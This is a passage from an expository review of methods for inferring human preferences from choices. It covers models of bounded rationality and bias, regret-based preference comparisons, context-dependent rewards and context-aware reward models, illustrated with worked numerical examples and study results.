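In practice the observer knows much less. Beth's route also fits someone who was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. Evans and colleagues therefore infer five things together: the person's rewards, her beliefs about which places are open, whether she discounts and foresees it, her k, and how noisy her choices are. They apply Bayes' rule,

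P(person | path) ∝ P(path | person) × P(person),

starting from uniform priors over bounded ranges and checking every combination on a coarse grid of values. The result is a joint distribution, which keeps track of how the unknowns depend on one another. If Beth firmly believed the noodle shop was open, her path suggests that she likes noodles a lot. If she didn't believe it, her path says nothing about noodles.

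In one of their examples, someone chooses the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, because she took the trouble to avoid temptation once, and temptation would lead her to the doughnuts even if she preferred the cafe.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. They showed 120 people two earlier lunches that suggested a liking for the cafe, followed by either Alice's path or Beth's, and asked them to rate four explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. Another 71 people saw one of the paths without background and wrote their own explanations, mentioning mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model's three leading explanations for each path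 matched theirs. In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches with two doughnuts and one cafe visit, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may well have been evenly split.

This is decent evidence that the model's inferences about behaviour roughly match people's, but it doesn't show that they are right. Alice is a drawing and has no true preference to check against, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human guesses. The model also builds in the normative assumption that the undiscounted total is what Alice wants and the pull of the nearby doughnut is interference. When applied to the lunch orders, where the woman picks salad when lunch is hours away and a burger when she is standing at the counter, it will tend to infer that being at the counter distorts her choice and that she wants the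 salad. Someone who thinks that hunger changes what is good to eat will reject both the assumption and the conclusion.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

Alice's k is the same at every street corner, but people seem to look further ahead in some situations than in others. Time pressure, for example, makes their planning shallower. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model this by training several simulated planners. The planners share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in one task, and use a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each situation.

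They tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of held-out actions that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of planners, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of planners, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
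| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary improves predictions of people's actions, but copying the actions without inferring any reward predicts them better still. The case for the method therefore depends on the reward it recovers, where the results are less clear. The new rewards correlate with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, while two training runs of the new method correlate with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the chooser model therefore changed the reward only slightly more than rerunning the same program did.

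Kim and colleagues sorted the moments of the crossing task into ten kinds by position and by how close the cars were. In all ten, the reward favoured moving up over doing nothing, but in six of them the participants more often did nothing. The second answer predicts this pattern, because it assumes that people's preferences stay the same and that their circumstances explain the hesitation. But the standard method's reward has the same pattern, and nobody tested either reward against one known to be true.

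### What people judge when they compare two clips

Context can belong in the chooser model even when nobody has made a mistake. Engineers who train robots and game-playing programs often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual chooser model adds up the reward inside each clip and applies Boltzmann choice to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by something other than these totals. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip of the speeding car, because the scrape reduces the reward a little and the crash hasn't happened yet.

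They propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how much a clip falls short of the best that anyone could have done from its starting point. Write V(s) for the most reward obtainable from situation s onwards. Where actions have certain outcomes,

regret of a clip = V(start) − (reward inside the clip + V(end)),

and the Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap in regret into a probability, favouring the clip with less.

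Suppose a traveller receives a reward of −1 for every step until they reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and a second shows two steps away from it, starting from the same square. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the traveller takes two steps and ends two squares further from the goal. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

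The difference also affects what can be learned from the data. If the reward for every step rises by 2, from −1 to 1, clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same preferences as before. Comparisons interpreted with that model therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, even though the best behaviour under the new one is to wander forever without reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people who choose by regret, the inferred reward always has the same best behaviour as the true one.

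To test how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game in which the rewards were dollar amounts, and kept 1,812 preferences from the 50 who showed that they understood it. Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they knew the true reward, which is rare in this field. The average prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person gave. The gain is small, but it carried over to behaviour. When the researchers split the data into small batches, the rewards inferred with the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often. With large batches, both models did well. The researchers had also designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but not the best route, which puts a model that assumes they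 can recognise the best route at a disadvantage.

### What a mistake can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people's mistakes can reveal information about their reward as well as obscure it. In one of their examples, a driver has two cars ahead of her and may care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans well merges between the cars either way, so a robot can't learn from watching her how much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't mind going slowly but swerves off the road to overtake if she likes speed, so the robot can tell which she prefers.

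Chan and colleagues measured the effect with simulated drivers who had one of four possible rewards. A robot watched each driver, knowing how far ahead she planned, and updated its beliefs about her reward. When she planned seven steps ahead, the robot's typical probability for her true reward stayed at its starting value of 25%. At five steps it rose to 44%, and at three steps to 50%. In a further set of small random worlds, they tried eight other kinds of irrationality, including optimism, several sorts of short-sightedness and random error. With enough observations, every kind except one modelled on loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

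For example, if a perfectly rational woman always ordered the salad at lunch, we could infer that she prefers it, but not by how much. But if a woman orders it 80% of the time and we know her β is 1, we can infer that the reward difference is 1.39.

The same contrast determines what an observer can learn from people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may err in any way at first, as long as her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer who copies her latest choice will do nearly as well as she does, but can't in general recover the rest of her reward. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time. Her behaviour fits a reward in which that option is far better than the others as well as it fits one in which all options are equally good.

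A learner who makes Boltzmann choices from an improving estimate of her reward gives away much more, because she goes on choosing the lesser options at rates that reflect their value. If N options are available, the observer can estimate the reward of each one from how often she has picked it so far:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all N options).

For a woman who chooses salad 80% of the time, this gives +0.69 for the salad and −0.69 for the burger, again 1.39 apart. The estimate is wrong at first because it includes choices she made before she had learned her own preferences, but those choices count for less and less. If her total error over T choices grows no faster than the square root of T, the observer's average error per choice also shrinks towards zero, as long as no option's share approaches zero.

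These results depend on the robot or the observer knowing which kind of mistake the person makes, which is hard to establish. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for that reason. To check the robot's inferences about real people, a researcher would first have to infer those people's rewards, and that would require a theory of their mistakes.

### A language model as the judge of bias

Describing each mistake in equations works for a grid of streets but is less practical for the comparisons that train language models, where people rate replies on any subject and may show dozens of biases. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to spot the bias.

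One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read about a woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, though it can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that bias influenced the chosen answer. The method then sets

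β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On their main dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which makes the formula close to a switch. An answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002.

That dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues paired the least biased option for each question with the most biased one. They simulated the preference labels instead of collecting them from people, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one. They then fitted a reward model to the labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

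| Unbiased labels to biased labels | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, ordinary training eliminated nearly all of its correct answers, while training with the judge's β clearly improved its accuracy. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge's β. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed β. Only 21 of those questions were used for testing, so its lead over the untrained model could be chance.

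The gains depend on whether the judge can detect the bias. The method beat fixed β by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but improved on it by at most one point on the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

A short calculation explains both the collapse and the rescue. Let d be the reward of the unbiased answer minus the reward of the biased one, for a single question. Training minimises

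Σ ln(1 + e^−βᵢd) + Σ ln(1 + e^βⱼd),

where the first sum runs over the labels that favour the unbiased answer and the second over those that favour the biased one. At d = 0 the slope of this function is

½ (sum of the βⱼ − sum of the βᵢ).

The function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so its lowest point lies on whichever side the slope at zero leads down to. The unbiased answer gets the higher reward exactly when its labels have the larger summed β. With one unbiased label, three biased ones and the same β for all, the biased answer wins three to one, whatever that β is. This is why every fixed value failed. The judge reverses the result if it gives the unbiased label more than three times the β of a biased label. With k = 30 that takes very little. If the two scores lie equally far on either side of θ, a gap of 0.073 between them is enough. (A real reward model shares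 its parameters across questions, so the rule holds only approximately in practice.)

The calculation also shows that the method needs to score the answer, not just the question. Horter and colleagues tried making β depend only on whether the question invited bias. Both answers to a question then had the same β, so the answer that most labels favored again got the higher reward. Accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with fixed β.

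But a β that depends on the answer is no longer a property of the person choosing. Suppose d = 1.39, and the judge would assign β = 1 if the person picked the unbiased answer and β = 0 if they picked the biased one. The formula then gives a probability of 80% for the unbiased answer and 50% for the biased one. These add up to 130%, so they can't describe how anyone chooses. The β here is a weight on the evidence, as Horter and colleagues say at several points, and the method amounts to a weighted vote in which the judge sets the weights.

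So the method reverses the result by adding the judge's opinion. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of held-out pairs, and the trained model presumably learned much of what it knows from the judge. Relying on the judge may be sensible for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine which answer is right, but it would be harder to defend for choices between salads and burgers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they override people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

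### When the model of mistakes is wrong

The main objection to explaining mistakes this way is that a wrong theory of someone's mistakes may be worse than no theory, and nobody has a complete one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that the relationship between what people want and what they do is far more complex than any of the commonly used models, including Boltzmann choice, and that these models may therefore produce systematic errors on real data. Some researchers try to learn the biases from behaviour instead of assuming them, but it is unclear whether choices alone contain enough information to do this.

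One reply is that any method has to assume some theory of mistakes. Treating every deviation as random noise is one such theory, and often a bad one. When Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and had the robot assume Boltzmann choice, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted walker heads for a nearby reward because she can't see the larger one further off. The robot assumes she can see both, and concludes that the large reward can't be much better than the small one.

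Approximate theories did better. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength beat one that treated mistakes as random noise. It even helped to assume the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount on the future when the person in fact planned only a few steps ahead. The people were all simulated, so the results don't show how close today's theories come to real behaviour. They do suggest that a theory of mistakes can be useful without being exact.

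In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) treat the objection as a question of degree and ask how accurate the model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. The worry is that a small error in the model could cause a catastrophic error in the reward. With two options and β = 1, this can happen when a person almost always chooses the same option, because tiny changes in behaviour then correspond to large changes in reward. Suppose a habit that the model leaves out adds one percentage point to the salad's share. If the true share was 50%, the inferred reward difference is wrong by 0.04, but if the true share was 98.9%, it is wrong by 2.4.

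A proof in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains a general version of this calculation. Once the rewards share a common zero point, the largest error in any reward is at most

2/(κβ) × the largest error in any choice probability,

where κ is the smallest probability that an option has in either the true or the estimated choices. So if every option keeps a reasonable share, small errors about behaviour cause only small errors in the reward. The practical damage is limited too. A system that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at most twice the largest error, because it can go wrong only between options whose estimates are close enough for the errors to swap them.

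Those limits don't help when the theory gets the direction of a mistake backwards. Horter and colleagues' bias judge did this for some biases, and they corrected it by reversing its scores, using 20 labelled examples of each bias. By the rule of summed β, the uncorrected judge would have strengthened the biased labels. They also report that the method did no harm even where the corrected judge was close to guessing, but they compared it with a model that was right 1.8% of the time and so had almost no room to get worse. A fairer test would start from mostly good labels and add a bad judge.

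The lunch orders show how much it matters which situation the system treats as distorting. Suppose one system treats noon as distorting and always orders salad, while another ignores the time of day, finds a reward difference of 0 and tosses a coin. The coin toss loses the woman an average of 0.69 in reward per lunch, whichever explanation is true. If noon does distort her choices, always ordering salad loses her nothing. If hunger changes what she wants and both her orders are genuine, always ordering salad loses her 1.39 at noon and nothing in the morning, which averages 0.69, the same as the coin toss. But if the morning order is the distorted one, she wants the burger every day, and always ordering salad loses her 1.39 per lunch, twice as much as the coin toss.

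## Third answer: let the reward itself depend on context

The third answer treats both of the woman's lunch orders as reflecting what she wanted when she made them. Instead of one reward r(A) for each option, the model learns r(A, context), so the salad's reward can be 1.39 higher than the burger's in the morning and 1.39 lower at noon. If hunger changes what she wants, neither order is a mistake, and a system that overrules one of them will sometimes bring her the wrong lunch. People who favour this answer think much apparent inconsistency is a sensible response to a changed situation.

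### The last apple

The best-known example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit basket with one apple left goes round a dinner table. A guest who would enjoy the apple takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. The second apple changes her choice even though she would leave it in the basket, yet nobody at the table would think her confused. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

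Suppose, using invented percentages, that she takes a lone apple 10% of the time, so the odds of apple to nothing are 1 to 9. Boltzmann choice keeps those odds for each apple when a second, identical one is added, so the odds of taking either apple are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If she actually takes one 80% of the time (40% for each apple), no single reward for an apple fits both baskets, but a reward that depends on context does. With β = 1 and the reward for taking nothing set at 0, the reward for an apple is ln(40/20), or +0.69, when there are two and ln(10/90), or −2.20, when there is only one, a difference of 2.89.

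A bias term of −2.89 would fit equally well, as it did for the lunch orders. If the term is a bias, the guest wants the apple but her manners stop her from taking it, so a helpful robot should put the last apple on her plate. Most people would tell the robot to leave it in the basket. They think she also wants to avoid being rude, but the percentages don't show that.

Some sensible reversals don't require a new reward. In an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. The usual explanation is that she wanted a good steak all along, and a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook one. A system should follow the diner's new choice but not the phone buyer's, although in both cases the menu changed only the person's beliefs.

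### If every difference counts

The guest's defence depends on describing her options more finely. "An apple" becomes "the last apple" or "one of two apples", and she can consistently want one and decline the other. But if every such redescription is allowed, any set of choices can be made consistent. The students whose social security numbers influenced their bids on chocolates are consistent too, if chocolates after writing 12 and chocolates after writing 87 are different goods. No amount of data could refute this, because nobody ever chooses between those two goods.

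The philosopher John Broome named this the emptiness problem in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument, which starts with a man named Maurice. Given the choice, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, whereas turning down Rome carries no such shame. There are then two ways of staying at home, and the ranking

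home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

has no circle in it. Maurice's explanation is believable, but someone could break any circle in the same way, with or without a believable explanation, and Broome asks where it will end.

In reply, he offers two ways to limit redescription. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the requirement of indifference, people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between two outcomes whose differences couldn't justify a preference. For a reward model, the first means leaving a contextual feature out of the reward's inputs, while the second means including it but forcing the reward to be the same whatever its value. Either way, r(chocolates, 12) = r(chocolates, 87), and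 the chooser model has to account for any effect of the number.

Both rules require someone to decide which differences can justify a preference. That is easy for the digits of a social security number and fairly easy for the last apple, but harder for Maurice. If not wanting to look like a coward is a good reason to go up a mountain, then staying at home counts as two different options and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise, they are circular. On Mamou's reading, Maurice's preferences are inconsistent under both of Broome's rules, but somebody who cares more about courage could apply the same rules and find them consistent.

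Broome knew that he was bringing in a judgement about reasons, and he argued that nobody can do without one. He was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that a person may rationally prefer anything to anything as long as her preferences are consistent. We can't judge whether preferences are consistent until we know which outcomes are the same, and we can't learn that from the preferences themselves. Someone who refuses to judge reasons therefore has to accept every pattern of choice.

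The philosopher James Dreier tried in 1996 to avoid this conclusion by asking the person instead. As Mamou describes the test, Maurice has to imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If he would prefer to stay at home, he does care about what he turns down, and his circular preferences are harmless. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason concerns Rome and home, so Dreier's question about mountaineering would not reveal it, even though her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. To detect every such reason, the questioner would have to treat each option as a different outcome for each alternative it might displace, which makes 90 outcomes for ten options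 offered in pairs.

Mamou concludes that decision theory gives no guidance on how to describe a choice. It takes a description as given, assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the person, and works out what follows. Choosing the description requires a separate theory. In machine learning, the engineer who lists a reward model's inputs chooses the description, usually without such a theory.

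### Properties and the reasons for a choice

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, go some way towards such a theory. They assume that a person sees an option as a bundle of properties and cares about only some of them. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat, and ignore whether its label has an odd number of letters. The properties that affect her choice are the *motivationally salient* ones. An explanation of her choices then has two parts: a list of the salient properties in each context, and a single ranking of bundles of properties that holds in every context. She chooses option x in context K if

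salient properties of x in K ≽ salient properties of y in K, for every option y on offer,

where ≽ means "ranks at least as high as".

Context can enter this model in two ways. It can change which properties are salient, which Dietrich and List call context-variance. For example, some occasions make a person think about her diet and others don't. In context-relatedness, the salient properties include facts about how an option relates to the situation, such as whether taking it would be polite. The dinner guest is an example, since she always cares about politeness and only the last apple is impolite to take. Another is a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedure, and against it if they didn't.

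Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects and other failures of reasoning often involve context-variance, and that more sophisticated conduct, such as following a norm, often involves context-relatedness. If this always held, an engineer could use the reward to model contexts that change what an option amounts to, and the bias term to model contexts that only change what the person notices.

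They say that it doesn't always hold, and the lunch orders show one reason an engineer couldn't rely on it anyway. Perhaps hunger makes the woman notice how filling a lunch is, which would be context-variance. Or perhaps she always wants a lunch that matches her appetite, and only the burger does so at noon, which would be context-relatedness. Under both accounts, she orders a salad in the morning and a burger at noon.

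Properties do help with the emptiness problem in another way, because they recur in new combinations. If the guest declined the last apple because taking it would be impolite, she will probably decline the last chocolate too. A reward model with an input for "last one left" can make that prediction, which could turn out to be wrong. A model that treats each apple on each evening as a separate good makes no prediction about chocolates. Testing a model on choices it hasn't seen therefore rules out the most extravagant redescriptions.

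But features that distort choices can pass the same test. Someone who tends to order the first item on a menu will do so even in restaurants she has never visited, so "listed first" predicts her orders well. That doesn't mean she wants her food to be listed first. Prediction can show that a contextual feature regularly affects her choices, but it doesn't settle Broome's question of whether the feature gives her a reason to choose.

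### Telling a reward model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, applied the third answer to the comparisons that train chatbots. They start from a distinction in Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. A value judgement is *basic* if the person means it to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and *non-basic* otherwise. "An apple is better than nothing" is a non-basic judgement for the dinner guest. Pitis and colleagues think that many or most of the judgements people make when they compare two chatbot replies are also non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it, and the better advice about etiquette may depend on the country. Annotators who don't know the context have to guess it, and those who guess differently will disagree. In the studies that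 Pitis and colleagues cite, annotators agree with each other about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They propose specifying the context before comparing the replies. If i is the user's intent, meaning everything she wants, and u(i, y) is the reward of reply y given that intent, the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with u(i, y) as the reward.

Usually the system has only the user's prompt x, which leaves several contexts z open. It can then average over them:

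u(x, y) = Σ P(z given x) × u(x and z, y).

If a lunch-ordering system assigned a 70% probability to the woman ordering at noon, the salad's lead over the burger would be 0.3 × 1.39 − 0.7 × 1.39, or −0.56, so it would order the burger. Pitis and colleagues also prove that the total error is at most the error from misjudging the context plus the error from misjudging the replies once the context is known.

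A method like this needs a reward model that uses the context it is given. The datasets built to test for this contain prompts where only the context determines which reply is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply stresses vitamin C and the history of the Hawaiian pizza, and the other stresses sales and supply chains. The first reply is better if the user is a high-school student writing for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is entering a business competition. The datasets have 11,167 prompts of this kind, each with two contexts. Each context is written both as a short criterion that says what matters and as a longer scenario that only implies it.

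GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote nearly all of this data. The researchers began with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. They had the model write two criteria and two replies for each, criticise its own work, then write the scenarios and criticise those. This process eliminated most of the prompts. The researchers then judged 100 criteria cases and 100 scenario cases without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

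They took an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which they call Mistral RM, and trained it further on roughly 34,000 comparisons. About 20,000 came from the new datasets, with one randomly chosen side of each reversal included. The remaining 13,333 were ordinary comparisons with a bland context such as "Overall quality". They placed the context as text before the conversation. The table shows how often each model preferred the right reply when given the context.

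| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, before training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM, after training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all four models scored between 50% and 52%, as expected when the better reply depends entirely on the context. The first two columns favor the trained model because their test cases came from the same process as its training data. Multifaceted Bench is a better test because another team made it, and the trained model still beat Llama 3 by 10 points on it. GPT-4 Turbo was at a disadvantage because it scored each reply with a whole number, so the researchers had to break its ties at random. The scores are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the larger models in the table.

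The results on real people's preferences were less impressive. Pitis and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge pairs of chatbot replies. Nobody had recorded what the visitors wanted from a reply. The model agreed with them 77.2% of the time without any context, and 78.1% of the time when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies. Agreement reached 90.9% only when GPT-4 had also seen which reply the visitor preferred. The model could therefore use a good context when it had one, but a context written with that knowledge can give the answer away.

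Models also ignored contexts that should have reversed their verdicts. In one test, the context was an instruction to rate poor replies higher because the aim was to collect bad examples. A smaller Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters still agreed with the original labels on one benchmark 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% without any context. The trained model did better, with its agreement falling from 91.3% to 29.3%. On Chatbot Arena, however, its agreement fell only from 77.2% to 51.8%, whereas reversing all its verdicts would have lowered it to about 23%.

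A context can also describe a person instead of an occasion. The researchers wrote profiles of five imaginary users with GPT-4 Turbo's help and had it answer the test questions as each of them. The trained model matched 52.8% of these answers with no profile and 80.3% with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo had to infer the profile from a user's earlier choices, the trained model matched 63.7% of the answers with two choices and 76.2% with 32. This suggests that a short description could provide much of the benefit of a separate reward model for each person, though here the same language model helped invent the users and answered for them.

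Building the datasets already required Broome's judgement about which differences are good reasons. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo required both criteria to be ones that reasonable people might adopt, so the datasets contain only differences that GPT-4 Turbo treated as good reasons. That suits the datasets' purpose, but it means the reward model was never trained on contexts it should ignore, such as a user's social security number or the order of the replies. The training teaches the model to use the context it receives, so somebody still has to decide which contexts to provide.

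### Calibrated features

Pitis and colleagues let context change the reward in any way, which takes thousands of examples to learn. A household robot can't ask its owner thousands of questions. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reduces the number of questions by restricting how context can change the reward. In its main example, a robot carrying things around a kitchen can pass directly over the stove when the stove is off but should keep away when it is hot. The owner's view of safety and efficiency is the same in both cases, but heat makes distance from the stove matter more for safety.

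They express this with *calibrated features*. A base feature φᵢ(s) measures one aspect of the state s of the kitchen, such as the robot's distance from the stove, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated feature φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s) takes that measurement together with the whole state and returns an adjusted value, also between 0 and 1. In their experiments the reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted values:

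R(s) = Σ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(s).

The weights θ represent how the owner trades one feature off against another. They stay the same in every context, unlike the diner's weights in Tomlinson and Benson's model of the restaurant, which shifted with the set of options.

The simulated owners in the experiments judged stove distance by a definite rule. Write d for the distance and h for the heat, both from 0 to 1. The adjusted value is 1 if h = 0. Otherwise it is

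(d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3,

cut off below at 0 and above at 1. A value of 1 means that the robot is respecting the stove fully.

Suppose the robot can hold a block in one of two places. Place A is 0.5 from the stove and 0.9 from a laptop, and place B is 0.9 from the stove and 0.3 from the laptop. The owner gives stove distance a weight of 1 and laptop distance a weight of 0.5, and in this example context doesn't affect the laptop feature. (The places and weights are invented, and the rule for the stove is the one above.)

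| Heat | Stove value at A | Stove value at B | Reward at A | Reward at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

With the stove off, distance from it makes no difference, and A scores higher because it is further from the laptop. With a little heat, B scores higher. At full heat, even B is closer to the stove than the owner would like, so its lead shrinks from 0.70 to 0.31. The preferred place changes even though the weights are 1 and 0.5 in every row.

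The owner's choices between A and B aren't enough to show that the weights stayed the same, because the choice would also switch from A to B if the owner used the unadjusted distances and raised the weight on the stove from 0 to 1 as it warmed up. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore use a *contextual feature query*. The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given the context, or that there is no difference. For a cold stove, an owner who follows the simulated rule would answer "no difference" however far the robot is from the stove in each state.

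The robot learns each calibrated feature by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to these answers, with the adjusted values φ′(s₁) and φ′(s₂) in place of rewards. If P is the resulting probability that the person picks the first state, each answer has a loss of −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P), where y is 1 if she picked the first state, 0 if she picked the second, and ½ if she saw no difference. When y = ½, the loss is lowest at P = ½, so training on a tie brings the two adjusted values closer together. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave ties ten times the weight of other answers, because the robot learns from them where a feature has stopped mattering. The robot then asks ordinary questions about which state the person prefers and uses the answers to find the weights. For another owner or a different task, it needs to learn only new weights.

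### Ten times fewer questions

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil across a table. The competing method trained one network on several rewards at once, in the hope that it would learn the effects of context by itself. Each method had 100 preparatory questions when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. Both then had to learn ten new rewards from a few ordinary comparisons.

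In the block setting, with five comparisons and a stove that could be hot or cold, the rewards from calibrated features picked the better of two states 80.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the best version of the competing method. This gap of 14.9 percentage points was the largest. With five or ten comparisons, the lead ranged from 5.3 to 14.9 points when context affected a single feature, and from 3.9 to 9.8 points when it affected all three. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

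The tenfold saving does not count the preparatory questions. Suppose both methods start with 100 of these, and then the competing method needs 100 comparisons for each new reward while calibrated features need 10. The totals for one reward are 200 and 110, a saving of less than half. For twenty rewards they are 2,100 and 300, a sevenfold saving. Calibrated features therefore help most when a robot has many tasks, or many owners who agree on how heat changes the importance of distance.

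The simulation also suited the method. The true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes, and when context affected only one feature, that feature was identified for the method. The experiment shows how much an engineer gains when the assumption is true, but not how often people's preferences fit it, and some may not. If an owner decides that speed matters more than safety when she is late for work, context has changed the weights, so a model with calibrated features and fixed weights would get her preferences wrong.

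Even in simulation, the robot didn't fully learn the case that motivates the method. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the calibrated features failed to capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. They attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important parts of the space. In the stove formula, for example, the true value next to the stove is 1 at zero heat and 0 at any heat above that. Heat drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost never be exactly 0, so the robot gets no examples with the stove off. The problem didn't appear when the researchers used a few fixed levels of heat, including "off".

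They used fixed levels in their study with 12 human participants. Each participant spent 70 to 90 minutes with the researchers and answered 100 contextual feature queries about how far a robot should keep a utensil from a person, and another 100 about how far its hand should stay from a stove. For each feature, the participants then inspected four unlabelled models, trained on 0, 25, 50 and 100 of their own answers, and rated how well each one captured what they wanted on a scale from 4 to 28.

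| Answers used | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Participants rated all three trained models significantly higher than the untrained one, and the model trained on 50 answers significantly higher than the one trained on 25. Going from 50 to 100 answers added little. The researchers estimated that 100 queries would take eight to ten minutes, so a person could apparently teach a robot one such feature in about five minutes. However, the participants judged coloured pictures of each model's values and did not watch a robot act on them.

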